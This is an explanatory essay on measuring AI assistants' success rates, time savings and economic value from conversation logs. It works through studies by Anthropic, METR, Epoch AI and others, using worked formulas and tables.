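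Success rose with the user's expertise, which Claude rated on a five-point scale from novice to expert. This meant expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when automating a reconciliation. Anthropic adjusted the results to compare sessions from the same month, with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and with users in the same broad occupational group.

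| Result | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's.

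The measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Even experts reached verified success in only about a third of sessions, though more than nine in ten were at least partly successful. Some of the sessions without verified success must have fallen short of full success, but others may have gone well without leaving evidence. About 14% of sessions involved planning or exploring existing software, which often produces nothing to test or commit.

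It helps to write the verified success rate V as a product:

V = S × E

Here S is the share of sessions that Claude judges successful, and E is the share of those that leave hard evidence. Two groups can have different values of V because one succeeds more often or because one leaves more evidence. Expertise probably affects both. Claude rated expertise partly by what the user asked it to verify, and a user who tells the agent to run the tests is more likely to have passing tests in the log. The relationship between expertise and verified success is therefore partly a result of how they were measured. A separate problem is that one model graded both. The objection about measurement applies less to the results for partial success, which show a smaller but still substantial gap.

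Despite its name, verified success also depends partly on Claude's judgment, because Claude decides whether a commit matches the work and whether a user's words count as confirmation. A commit shows that someone saved the code, but not whether the code was correct or stayed in use.

### The manager and the engineer

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29% of the time. The two groups reached at least partial success at almost the same rate, 89% and 88%. Managers had the highest rate of verified success among the ten largest occupational groups, slightly ahead of software engineers.

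Managers might be good at directing an agent for the same reasons they are good at directing people. But Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for, which counts as a hard signal of success. An engineer might read the code, see that it works and close the window without saying so.

This could produce the whole difference. Suppose managers and engineers both succeed in 80% of sessions, and tests or commits confirm 30% of each group's successes. Of the remaining successes, managers explicitly confirm 15% and engineers 5%. The verified success rate would then be 32% for managers and 27% for engineers, a gap of more than five points between groups that succeed equally often. Reporting tests and commits separately from users' confirmations would help show whether something like this happened.

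### Silence and misplaced thanks

Several ordinary endings receive different grades depending on the measure.

| What happens | Satisfaction from wording | Judged success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gets a good answer and types nothing more | No evidence | Probably yes | No, unless there is a test or commit |
| The user gives thanks for a wrong answer | Satisfied | Yes, unless the grader spots the error | Possibly, if the grader misses the error and takes the thanks as confirmation |
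| The user complains, gets a fix and uses it | Dissatisfied at first | Probably yes | Yes, if the session contains hard evidence |

A user's silence is a problem because a grader can easily treat it as evidence. Anthropic warns researchers that Claude will judge every conversation if a question requires it, even when a conversation contains little evidence, and recommends including an explicit "n/a" option. Microsoft's completion prompt has no such option, so the grader must assign one of the three labels even to a conversation that ends after one answer.

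Potts and Sudhof (2026) argue in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that conversations often fail without the user complaining. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the WildChat dataset. Claude identified some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ended abruptly and without explanation. Other users accepted a confident wrong answer, or received a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

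The 79% figure depends partly on how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. A walkaway is also a doubtful sign of failure, because a satisfied user can leave just as abruptly, as happens in web search, where it is called "good abandonment".

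Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures were much less common, but most were still invisible. The drop is informative about the models, but the persistence of invisible failures is less so, because no user saw the new answers or could complain about them. Still, in longer conversations, users didn't remark on half of the failures, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of success.

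When a user thanks the assistant for a wrong answer, every measure taken from the log can be wrong. A grader that knows more than both the user and the assistant has the best chance of catching the error. Potts and Sudhof used such a grader, Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than the models whose answers it checked. A company that grades its newest model with the same model lacks this advantage.

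A measure based on wording can also make the opposite mistake and penalize an assistant for being right. Anthropic summarizes early results from the Oxford lab in which users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed with them. If Claude tells the analyst that a growth assumption is unrealistic and the analyst objects, the measure will record dissatisfaction, even though the warning may have been the most useful part of the session.

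### Complaints and productive friction

A complaint doesn't always mean that a conversation failed, because people also complain about work they intend to use. Anthropic's coding study includes complaints and retries, which are easy to count, among its signs of trouble. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford lab's study of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, classified how users responded to Claude's output. In moderate-stakes tasks, such as work for an internal team, criticism and requests for specific changes were the main response in 18% of conversations. Outright rejection was the main response in only 1% to 2% of conversations at any level of stakes.

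They also measured friction, which they defined as anything in a conversation that impedes or slows the user's progress. Claude found friction in 49.7% of conversations. It attributed 19.4% of these cases to the user, usually for an underspecified request, and 38.6% to the assistant. In the remaining 42%, problems on both sides compounded each other, such as when the user left something out and the assistant guessed wrong. Counting retries as assistant failures would attribute all of this friction to the assistant.

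For each conversation with friction, Claude also judged whether the friction was productive, unproductive or mixed. Friction was productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning, and unproductive if it led to confusion, delay or a failure to make progress. Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of these conversations, and the results depended on what they did. Outcomes were productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Both responses would normally count as dissatisfaction under a rule like the one in *Reading Between the Lines*, which treats pointing out a flaw as a sign that the previous answer was unsatisfactory. Even when the rule is right about that answer, it may give the wrong impression of the whole conversation.

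Friction was common and often productive in a third of topics, including debugging software and developing a brand identity. Those topics accounted for 40.8% of the tasks with serious consequences, so counting every retry as a failure would underrate much of the most important work.

These results do not mean that friction improves conversations, because people who challenge an assistant's reasoning may know more about the subject and might have done well anyway. Shao and colleagues also checked the labels only lightly, comparing Claude's answers to each question with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Initial accuracy was 56%, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100% on those samples, which is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations. "Productive" is also a weaker standard than "successful", since a user can clarify a request and still get a wrong answer.

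The type of retry seems to matter more than the number of retries. Rewording the same request led to unproductive friction in 19.8% of cases, compared with 40.4% when users reworded a request after removing an image.

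## Time saved

The analyst's 15-minute session succeeded, but measuring how much the assistant helped also requires knowing how long the work took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. Log studies usually report the ratio of these two durations.

### Factors and percentages

The time savings factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. With Y0 and Y1 again standing for hours without and with AI,

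F = Y0 / Y1

The percentage saving is the share of the original time that the AI removes:

S = 1 − Y1/Y0 = 1 − 1/F

A job that falls from five hours to one has a factor (F) of 5 and a saving (S) of 80%. Since F = 1/(1 − S), a saving of 90% is a factor of 10 and a saving of 95% is a factor of 20. When the saving is high, a few percentage points change the factor a lot. A factor below 1 means the AI slowed the person down.

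A percentage time saving can be converted to a speedup factor for a single task, but converting an average saving does not give the average factor. Two tasks with savings of 50% and 95% have speedup factors of 2 and 20, which average 11. Their average saving is 72.5%, which converts to a factor of 3.6.

An average of either kind also doesn't give the share of working hours saved. Someone who cuts a 10-minute email to one minute saves 90%, and someone who cuts a 10-hour report to nine hours saves 10%. The average saving is 50%, but together they save 69 of 610 minutes, or about 11%.

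### Two questions for Claude

For its November 2025 study, Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from the free and individual paid plans of Claude.ai. It had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do what the assistant had done in each conversation, and how many minutes the user had spent. For the user's time, Anthropic told Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic reading and typing speeds, and time spent thinking and reviewing. Claude was also to include any time spent running code or carrying out suggestions outside the conversation, which a transcript seldom shows.

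Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task. Its overall averages weight those medians by the number of conversations. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses medians because Claude sometimes gives implausible estimates, such as that a programming job would take a person years. A single estimate of two working years, about 4,000 hours, would add four hours to the mean of a thousand conversations but barely move the median.

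By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. Most tasks had savings between 50% and 95%, but a few fell well outside that range.

| Task or group of tasks | Estimated saving | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25 |
| Hardware problems | 56% | 2.3 |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5 |
| Writing invoices, memos and similar documents | 87% | 7.7 |
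| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10 |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% | 20 |
| Developing a curriculum | 96% | 25 |

The curriculum figure comes from work that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours and that users finished in 11 minutes. Anthropic attributes the low figure for diagnostic images to how quickly experts already check them. Task length also varied, from about two hours for management tasks to half an hour or less for food preparation tasks such as pricing a menu.

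### Consistency is not accuracy

Anthropic ran two checks on the first question. In one, it reworded the question, for example by replacing the skilled professional with an "employee with appropriate skills," and asked Claude each version for 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude's answers to the different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale.

This shows that the estimates do not depend much on phrasing, whereas Claude's answers to some other questions have turned out to be fragile. It is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. If Claude overestimated the length of every job by a factor of three, it would do so under any wording, and the correlation would be just as high.

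Different models' estimates of task length can also be closely correlated but differ widely in size. The research group Epoch AI asked three models from different companies how long an engineer without AI would need to write each of 7,524 code changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a logarithmic scale, the correlations between pairs of models were 0.95 to 0.98. But for the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. A task could therefore have a factor of 12 based on one model's estimate and 5 based on another's.

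The second check compared estimates with ground truth, the tracked hours for 1,000 of the JIRA tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the time for each ticket from its title and description alone. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the tracked times, compared with 0.50 for estimates the developers had made in advance. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the tickets from shortest to longest.

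Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for how well they rank the tickets by time, but the gap is wider when the size of the differences counts. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with tracked time was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers, so their estimates account for about 21% and 45% of the variation on that scale. Giving Claude ten tickets with their true times as examples raised its logarithmic correlation slightly, to 0.48, but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

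Claude did respectably given that it had much less information than the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. However, the test covers only software and uses tickets rather than conversations. Claude can see the finished work in a conversation, which should help.

### Short jobs too long, long jobs too short

On the JIRA tickets, Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, so its estimates were bunched closer together than the real times. Some bunching is reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about a job should guess near the typical length, but Claude's estimates were much more bunched than the developers' estimates. They were also too high overall.

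Suppose Claude compresses differences in job length, so that it estimates 2 × √(T/2) hours for a job that takes T hours. It would be right about two-hour jobs, but it would estimate one hour for a half-hour job and four hours for an eight-hour job. These estimates rank the jobs correctly, but they imply that the eight-hour job takes four times as long as the half-hour job, when it actually takes 16 times as long.

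Estimated differences between occupations therefore tend to be too small, as Anthropic notes. If management tasks seem to take four times as long as menu planning, the true ratio may be larger. The estimates will also understate the change over time if people start bringing Claude much longer jobs.

The error in an average depends on the mix of jobs. With the invented formula, ten half-hour jobs would have an estimated mean of one hour, twice the true mean. Five half-hour jobs and five eight-hour jobs would have an estimated mean of 2.5 hours, when the true mean is 4.25. With nine half-hour jobs and one eight-hour job, the errors would nearly cancel, giving an estimated mean of 1.3 hours when the true mean is 1.25.

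These errors carry over into the estimates of time saved. If each job takes 15 minutes with AI, the half-hour job has a true speedup of 2x and an estimated speedup of 4x, while the eight-hour job has a true speedup of 32x and an estimated speedup of 16x. This makes log studies less reliable for finding out where AI helps least, because compression exaggerates the small real savings on short jobs.

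### The minutes with AI are a guess too

Neither check covered the second question, how long the user spent, and an error there matters just as much. If the analyst's 15 minutes were really 30, the factor would fall from 12 to 6, but the percentage saving would fall only from 92% to 83%.

Appel and colleagues asked Claude lightly modified versions of both questions for the January 2026 Economic Index. Across a million Claude.ai conversations, its estimates averaged 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it, a ratio of about 12. The 3.1 hours is more than double Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.4, but this is weak evidence that people had begun bringing Claude longer tasks. The earlier figure is based on medians, which are less affected by extreme estimates than averages are.

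Claude's estimates of the time users spent with AI hardly varied, averaging 15.8 minutes for the cluster of software requests and 14.7 minutes for personal life management. It estimated that a professional would need 3.3 and 1.8 hours without AI, which gives ratios of about 12.5 and 7.3. Nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the estimates without AI. People may in fact spend about a quarter of an hour on both kinds of task, or Claude may default to a typical session length because it has few clues about how long anyone spent reading or thinking. Timestamps could replace part of the guess, but they would also count time the user spent away from the task.

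The time estimates are harder to interpret for API records, where they averaged 1.7 hours without AI and five minutes with it, a ratio of about 20. A company's software may have sent the request automatically, in which case no person spent five minutes on it and the ratio doesn't describe a real user's speedup.

### Does education raise the savings?

Appel and colleagues also found that tasks with more demanding prompts had larger speedups. On Claude.ai, the average speedup was ninefold for tasks whose prompts took 12 years of schooling to understand (a high school education) and twelvefold for tasks whose prompts took 16 years (a college degree). Speedups were larger for the API at every level of schooling.

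The harder tasks also failed a little more often. Claude judged itself successful on 70% of tasks that required less than a high school education and on 66% of college-level ones. Prompts at higher education levels still had larger speedups when Appel and colleagues excluded tasks with low success rates, and when they separately discounted each speedup by the probability of success.

That discount may be too gentle, because a failed session can cost more than the time saved. Suppose that the assistant succeeds with probability p, and that after a failure the user does the whole job by hand. Let P be the time without AI and M the time spent in the session. The expected time with AI is then M + (1 − p)P, and the factor becomes

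F = P / (M + (1 − p)P)

If failed jobs still take the full time, the January averages of 3.1 hours without AI, 15.4 minutes with it and a 67% success rate give a speedup of about 2.4. Multiplying the original factor of 12 by 67% would give 8. Even with instant answers, the speedup could not exceed 3, because a third of the jobs would still take the full time.

Under the same assumption, college-level tasks lose almost all of their advantage over high school tasks. The factor for college-level tasks drops from 12 to about 2.4, and the factor for high school tasks drops from 9 to between 2.2 and 2.4, depending on whether their success rate is closer to 66% or 70%.

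Starting again from nothing is the worst case. Users often get something useful from a session that fell short, and Claude must have wrongly judged some sessions to be failures. The real figure probably lies between the two calculations, which are far apart.

### The analyst's factor

The analyst's session appears to have saved a lot of time. Claude might estimate that a professional would need 3 hours to build the financial model, and the session took 15 minutes, so the estimated speedup is a factor of 12.

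Suppose this analyst, who builds such models every month, would have needed only 2 hours without AI. If we also count the 45 minutes of checking after the session, the job took an hour with AI, so the speedup is a factor of 2.

Two corrections separate these figures. With P for the professional's hours, M for the time in the session and C for the checking afterwards, the analyst's own factor is

F = (P / M) × (Y0 / P) × (M / (M + C))

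or 12 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 2. The first correction replaces the imagined professional with the person who did the work. It could as easily have gone the other way, since a trainee who needed 6 hours would have had a factor of 6 even after the checking. The second can only lower the factor, and here it does most of the damage. Once a session is short, almost any checking will outweigh it: 45 minutes is little next to a 3-hour job but three times the length of the session.

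Anthropic says its estimates are probably too high because they leave out this later work. It cites randomized trials, most of which found smaller time savings.

### Timing people by their messages

METR published a smaller study in February 2026 that measured how long work took with AI instead of asking a model to estimate it. The study used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January.

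METR divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. If the analyst had typed messages at 9:02, 9:09 and 9:17, the session would have counted as 20 minutes. The method can overcount, because a ten-second message can add ten minutes, and it can undercount, because a developer who reads code for half an hour without typing adds nothing. But it is based on what people did, and it excludes most of their breaks.

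To estimate the time the work would take without AI, METR first had GPT-4o shorten the transcripts by summarizing the agent's actions but keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the "net successful output". Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, and so did work that existed only because of the agent, such as configuring it. The time the person spent on these things still counted, so every failure lowered the time savings factor. Anthropic's questions had no such rule, so the assistant got credit for its work whether or not the work succeeded.

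METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for eight more from the resulting code changes and issues. On average, GPT-5 came within a factor of two to three of the human figure. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, well above the correlations for both Claude's and the developers' estimates on the JIRA tickets. However, this comparison favors GPT-5, because its estimates were compared with other people's guesses, while the JIRA estimates were compared with tracked time.

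The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person and allowing for day-to-day variation. The estimates have errors of two or three times, so METR regards the results as good enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from 10 or 100, but not 4 from 6.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR considers each person's factor a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made them, partly because GPT-5 seems to have overestimated times. In most of the 34 comparisons, its estimate was longer than the human one. It also tended to treat a session as successful if the person left without complaint, an ambiguous signal that also complicates measures of success. Because it read each transcript separately, it could count the same work twice when someone failed and tried again in a new session.

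The staff were also faster than the imagined engineer at the work they specialized in. When METR asked several of them at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made them, every answer was below the factor calculated from their transcripts. These answers are weak evidence because the staff were guessing too, but they agree with the other comparisons.

People would not have done some of the work without AI. Someone who saves ten hours by using AI to build a tool has not gained ten hours if they would never have built it otherwise.

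The last reason applies to the working day as a whole. Suppose a researcher codes with an agent for four hours, with a factor of 4, and spends another four hours in meetings, which AI does not shorten. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20, so the factor for the day is 20/8 = 2.5.

The bound is soft because the gain for the whole day could exceed the gain for coding if the same researcher saved even more time on writing or analysis in a chat assistant. METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

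### Several agents at once

Coding agents can work for long stretches without help, so one person can run several in parallel. This changes what "time with AI" means.

Suppose a developer spends an hour supervising three agents at once, and each finishes a job that would have taken two hours by hand. The developer has done six hours' work in one, a factor of 6. A researcher who timed the three transcripts separately would count three hours of the developer's time and get a factor of 2. METR avoided this error by counting each 10-minute window only once, however many sessions the person was active in.

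Those who ran more agents generally had higher factors.

| Staff member | Agents running at once, on average | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The counts leave out subagents, which an agent launches by itself. Staff member A often had ten or more terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work unattended for one to three hours or longer.

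Data from seven people cannot show that running more agents causes the higher factor. A was also by far the heaviest user, and people may run several agents when they have the kind of work that agents do well. Part of the link is arithmetic, because unattended work adds to the output but not to the measured time. In A's most extreme session, the transcript contained two human messages, which asked the agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 valued the work at 785 minutes, and the factor was 196, which implies that METR counted about four minutes of A's time. Whether four minutes is right depends on what A did while the agent worked and how long A spent reading the result.

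Time per task is hard to measure in experiments too. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged METR's own measurements of it unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. When a person moves between five tasks in ten minutes, it is not obvious how long each one took.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by not timing the person. For each of 41 core Codex contributors, it added up the estimated hours an engineer would have needed without AI for all the code the contributor worked on in a calendar day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these days contained an estimated 24 hours of work or more, up from less than 1% in the third quarter of 2025. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the models' estimates. If the estimates were 2.5 times too high, a day counted as 24 hours would contain less than ten hours of work.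 The increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because Epoch AI used the same models for every quarter. Like METR, Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### Comparing one model with the next

METR has since applied the approach to far more people in its part of the Anthropic Insights pilot. The Claude Code conversations in its sample came from individual users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic chose a period spanning a new Claude model's release so that METR could compare sessions before and after it.

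According to Anthropic, METR's early results show that newer models gave users a significant speedup over older ones. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation, though Anthropic does not give its size. METR had not published its full write-up by early December 2026.

Some errors in a single factor matter less when comparing models. If Claude doubles every estimate of the time without AI, both models' factors double and their ratio stays the same. Errors that differ between models do not cancel. For instance, a newer model might write longer code for the same request, and a grader might mistake the extra length for extra work. Users may also give a better model harder tasks, so that the two factors describe different work.

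## What the work is worth

The time the analyst saved isn't enough to determine what the financial model was worth. Researchers use "value" for at least four different amounts. The wage cost is what a professional would earn for doing the same work without AI. The market price is what a buyer would pay for the finished product. The user's valuation is what the user would pay to keep the tool, or would have to be paid to give it up. The net gain is how much better off the user or their employer is than they would have been without AI.

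### One transcript, four values

Suppose the analyst and a bakery owner who wants a loan have identical 15-minute sessions and end up with the same financial model. Claude estimates that a professional would need three hours to build it, which would cost $148 at the median financial analyst's wage of $49.40 an hour. A freelancer would charge $300 for it.

The analyst would have needed two hours without AI and spent one hour with it, including 45 minutes of checking. AI therefore saved an hour of the analyst's time, worth about $49. The bakery owner would have applied for the loan without a forecast, but with one gets a lower interest rate and saves $2,000.

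| Meaning of value | Analyst | Bakery owner |
|---|---|---|
| Wage cost | $148 | $148 |
| Market price | $300 | $300 |
| Payment needed to give up AI for a month | $20 | $5 |
| Net gain | $49 | $2,000 |

All the dollar figures except the hourly wage are invented. If the bank had never opened the file, the owner would have gained nothing, but the transcript, the wage cost and the market price would have been the same.

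### Wage cost

Anthropic calculated wage costs in its November 2025 study by multiplying Claude's median time estimate for each task by the average wage in the matching occupation. It estimated that the average conversation covered work that would have cost $55 in labor. The average was $133 for management tasks, $119 for legal tasks, $82 for computer and mathematical tasks, and $8 for food preparation. Occupations with higher wages also tended to have longer tasks, so costs varied more than times did. Management tasks took at least four times as long as food preparation tasks but cost more than 16 times as much.

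The $55 is the cost of the work without AI, not the amount saved, because the user still spent time on it. If AI cut the time needed by 80% and the user's time cost the same per hour, the saving would be $44. Anthropic points out that wages leave out the cost of hiring someone and explaining the job, which would make the figure too low. The figure would be too high if Claude's work was worse than a professional's.

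Elsewhere Anthropic uses "task value" for the hourly wage alone, without the hours. The March 2026 edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the average task value on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, mostly because the mix of conversations changed. People asked more simple factual questions, such as about sports results and the weather, and coding moved to the API, so the average could fall without any individual conversation becoming less useful. Personal use also rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and an occupational wage is an odd measure of the value of answering a question that nobody would have paid a professional to answer.

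The wage also depends on matching the conversation to the right occupation. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared chat-log measures with a representative survey of American workers. They found that the chat-log measures tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that span many occupations. Managers and clerks both draft emails, for example, so the estimated value of the same work can change with the occupation chosen.

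Still, customers' choice of model suggests that the wage measure ranks tasks sensibly. Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models, costs API customers more per token. Its share of API use rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in a task's hourly wage. Customers seem willing to spend more on tasks from better-paid occupations, though they may also choose Opus because those tasks are harder.

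Token use shows a similar but noisy pattern. In the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic found that conversations matched to marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those matched to editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. But conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

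### Market price

Anthropic estimated what the work in each Claude Code session would cost on a freelance marketplace, using a model whose estimates it calibrated against a public dataset of real job postings. According to Anthropic, the average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a shift towards more expensive kinds of work doesn't fully explain the increase.

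Anthropic advises against reading the prices as literal dollar values. Sessions match job postings only loosely, and freelance rates differ from the cost of salaried work. As with the time savings factors, a constant error would cancel out in a comparison over time, but an error that grew with newer models would distort the 27% increase.

Even an accurate market price can overstate what the output is worth now. If anyone can get a financial model from an assistant in 15 minutes, few people will keep paying a freelancer $300 for one. The old price still matters for someone who would otherwise have hired the freelancer. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

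### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists can ask users directly what a tool is worth to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American AI users in March 2026. They asked each person to accept or refuse one hypothetical payment for giving up all AI tools for a month. They picked the amount at random from seven values between $1 and $500, then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each value.

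The median, the price at which half of users would refuse, was about $11.40, up from $3.40 in July 2025. The mean, the area under the curve up to $500, rose from $98 to $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a total consumer surplus (the benefit to users beyond what they pay) of about $172 billion a year. Nguyen's later update, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% higher than a year earlier. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, but the number of users had grown.

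Anthropic estimates the labor in one conversation at $55. The median user would accept about a fifth of that to give up every AI tool for a month. The two figures cover different groups of users and measure different things. Many conversations replace work that nobody would have paid for. When AI saves time at work, much of the benefit may go to the employer, and employees have little reason to count that benefit when deciding how much they would accept.

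The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of users place a very high value on AI. About 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute roughly $60 of the $124.50 mean. Their true valuations could be higher, but they might also accept less if someone actually offered them the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem with hypothetical questions but argue that it should affect each wave similarly, which makes the trend more reliable than the level.

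The respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI. About a quarter said they had access to a paid subscription. If that were true of all American users, that would be roughly 14% of adults. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used card transactions from 174 million consumers and found that only about 2.9% paid for a major AI service in April 2026. Employers and family members pay for some subscriptions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

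The survey measured how much money people would accept to give up AI, not how much they would pay to keep it. People usually ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the amount people would accept the right measure for a tool they already have, but it does not predict what a company could charge.

The valuation also doesn't apply to any one assistant. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much more about having AI than about which company provides it. Someone might want $100 to give up all AI tools but only $5 to switch from Claude to Gemini. Adding up the first amount across Claude's users would therefore greatly overstate what they would lose if only Claude disappeared.

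### Work that nobody would have done

The net gain from using AI depends on what would have happened without it, and some tasks would not have been done at all. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This work included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and experiments that would have taken too long by hand.

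This is a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents what share of work "no one would have done" without Claude, with answers in bands of 20 percentage points. People who thought the share was 1% or 19% would have chosen the same answer.

METR found a higher share in a much smaller sample. Its check of its time estimates against human ones included eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. According to METR, those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that person's work would have taken by hand.

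This extra work is worth something, but usually less than the time it would have taken by hand. Suppose a dashboard takes ten hours to build without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who would not spend ten hours on it but chooses to spend one presumably values it at between one and ten hours of work. The net gain is therefore between zero and nine hours, but a time savings calculation counts all nine.

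This can make a large difference to the total. Suppose someone uses AI to do 100 hours of manual work in 25 hours, a time savings factor of 4. The apparent saving is 75 hours. If 47 of the 100 hours were for work that would not otherwise have been done, the saving on the rest is about 40 hours. The extra work adds between zero and 35 hours, so the net gain is between 40 and 75 hours.

The upper limit does not hold when the obstacle was skill or money rather than time. One backend engineer at Anthropic used Claude to build a complex user interface that they said they could not have built alone. A professional might have needed only ten hours, but the engineer didn't have that option, so the result could be worth more to them than ten hours of a professional's work, just as the bakery owner's forecast was worth more than an analyst's wages.

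Anthropic's staff also reported that, for almost every kind of task, Claude modestly reduced the net time they spent and increased their output by more. If someone uses AI to debug twice as much code in the same number of hours, they save no time overall, so the value of the AI depends entirely on what the extra debugging is worth.

### From a faster task to a more productive day

A large speedup on some tasks produces a smaller gain across the whole job. The estimated gain depends on whether researchers measure the share of time spent on those tasks before or after workers start using AI.

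For the researcher who spends half of the working day coding with AI, at a factor of 4, and half in meetings, total output is 2.5 times what it would have been in the same hours without AI. But if coding took up half of the old workload, the same work now takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of a day. The researcher can do

1 / 0.625 = 1.6

times as much of the same mix of work. More generally, let F be the time savings factor, a the share of time spent on the faster tasks with AI, and b the share of the old workload that those tasks made up. Then the gain in output is

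G = aF + (1 − a), or equivalently G = 1 / (b/F + 1 − b)

The two formulas agree when they describe the same day. In the first example, coding would take 16 of the 20 hours of work without AI, so b = 0.8, and the second formula also gives 2.5. In the second example, coding falls from half of the working time without AI to a fifth with it.

Logs show something closer to a, because they record work that people do with AI. Using a can give a figure of 2.5, which values all the extra coding at the time it would have taken by hand. If each project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed number of meetings, the old workload is the better guide. If coding made up half of that workload, making it instant would at most double output, because the meetings would still take the same time.

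Anthropic has seen this kind of bottleneck among its own employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted the tools, but human attention became the limit. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

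### From conversations to the US economy

Anthropic used its time estimates to calculate how much AI could raise US labor productivity, or output per hour worked. The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how productivity gains add up. For small changes in an efficient economy, a gain in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the gain times the activity's share of the economy. Anthropic applied the theorem to tasks, weighting each task's gain by its share of wages.

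Let sₒ be occupation o's share of all US wages, hₒₜ the share of that occupation's time spent on task t, and Fₜ the time savings factor for the task. Spread over ten years, the annual gain is approximately

g = (1/10) × Σₒ sₒ Σₜ hₒₜ ln Fₜ

Claude estimated how workers divide their time, and the wage and employment figures came from official statistics. For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI made that work five times as fast, it would add 0.23 × ln 5, or about 0.37, to the sum for programmers. If programmers earned 1% of all US wages, this would add about 0.04 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Tasks that appeared too rarely in the conversations were counted as having no gain.

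The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year, which would make the average worker nearly 20% more productive after a decade. US productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so growth would roughly double. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain, and general and operations managers for about 6%.

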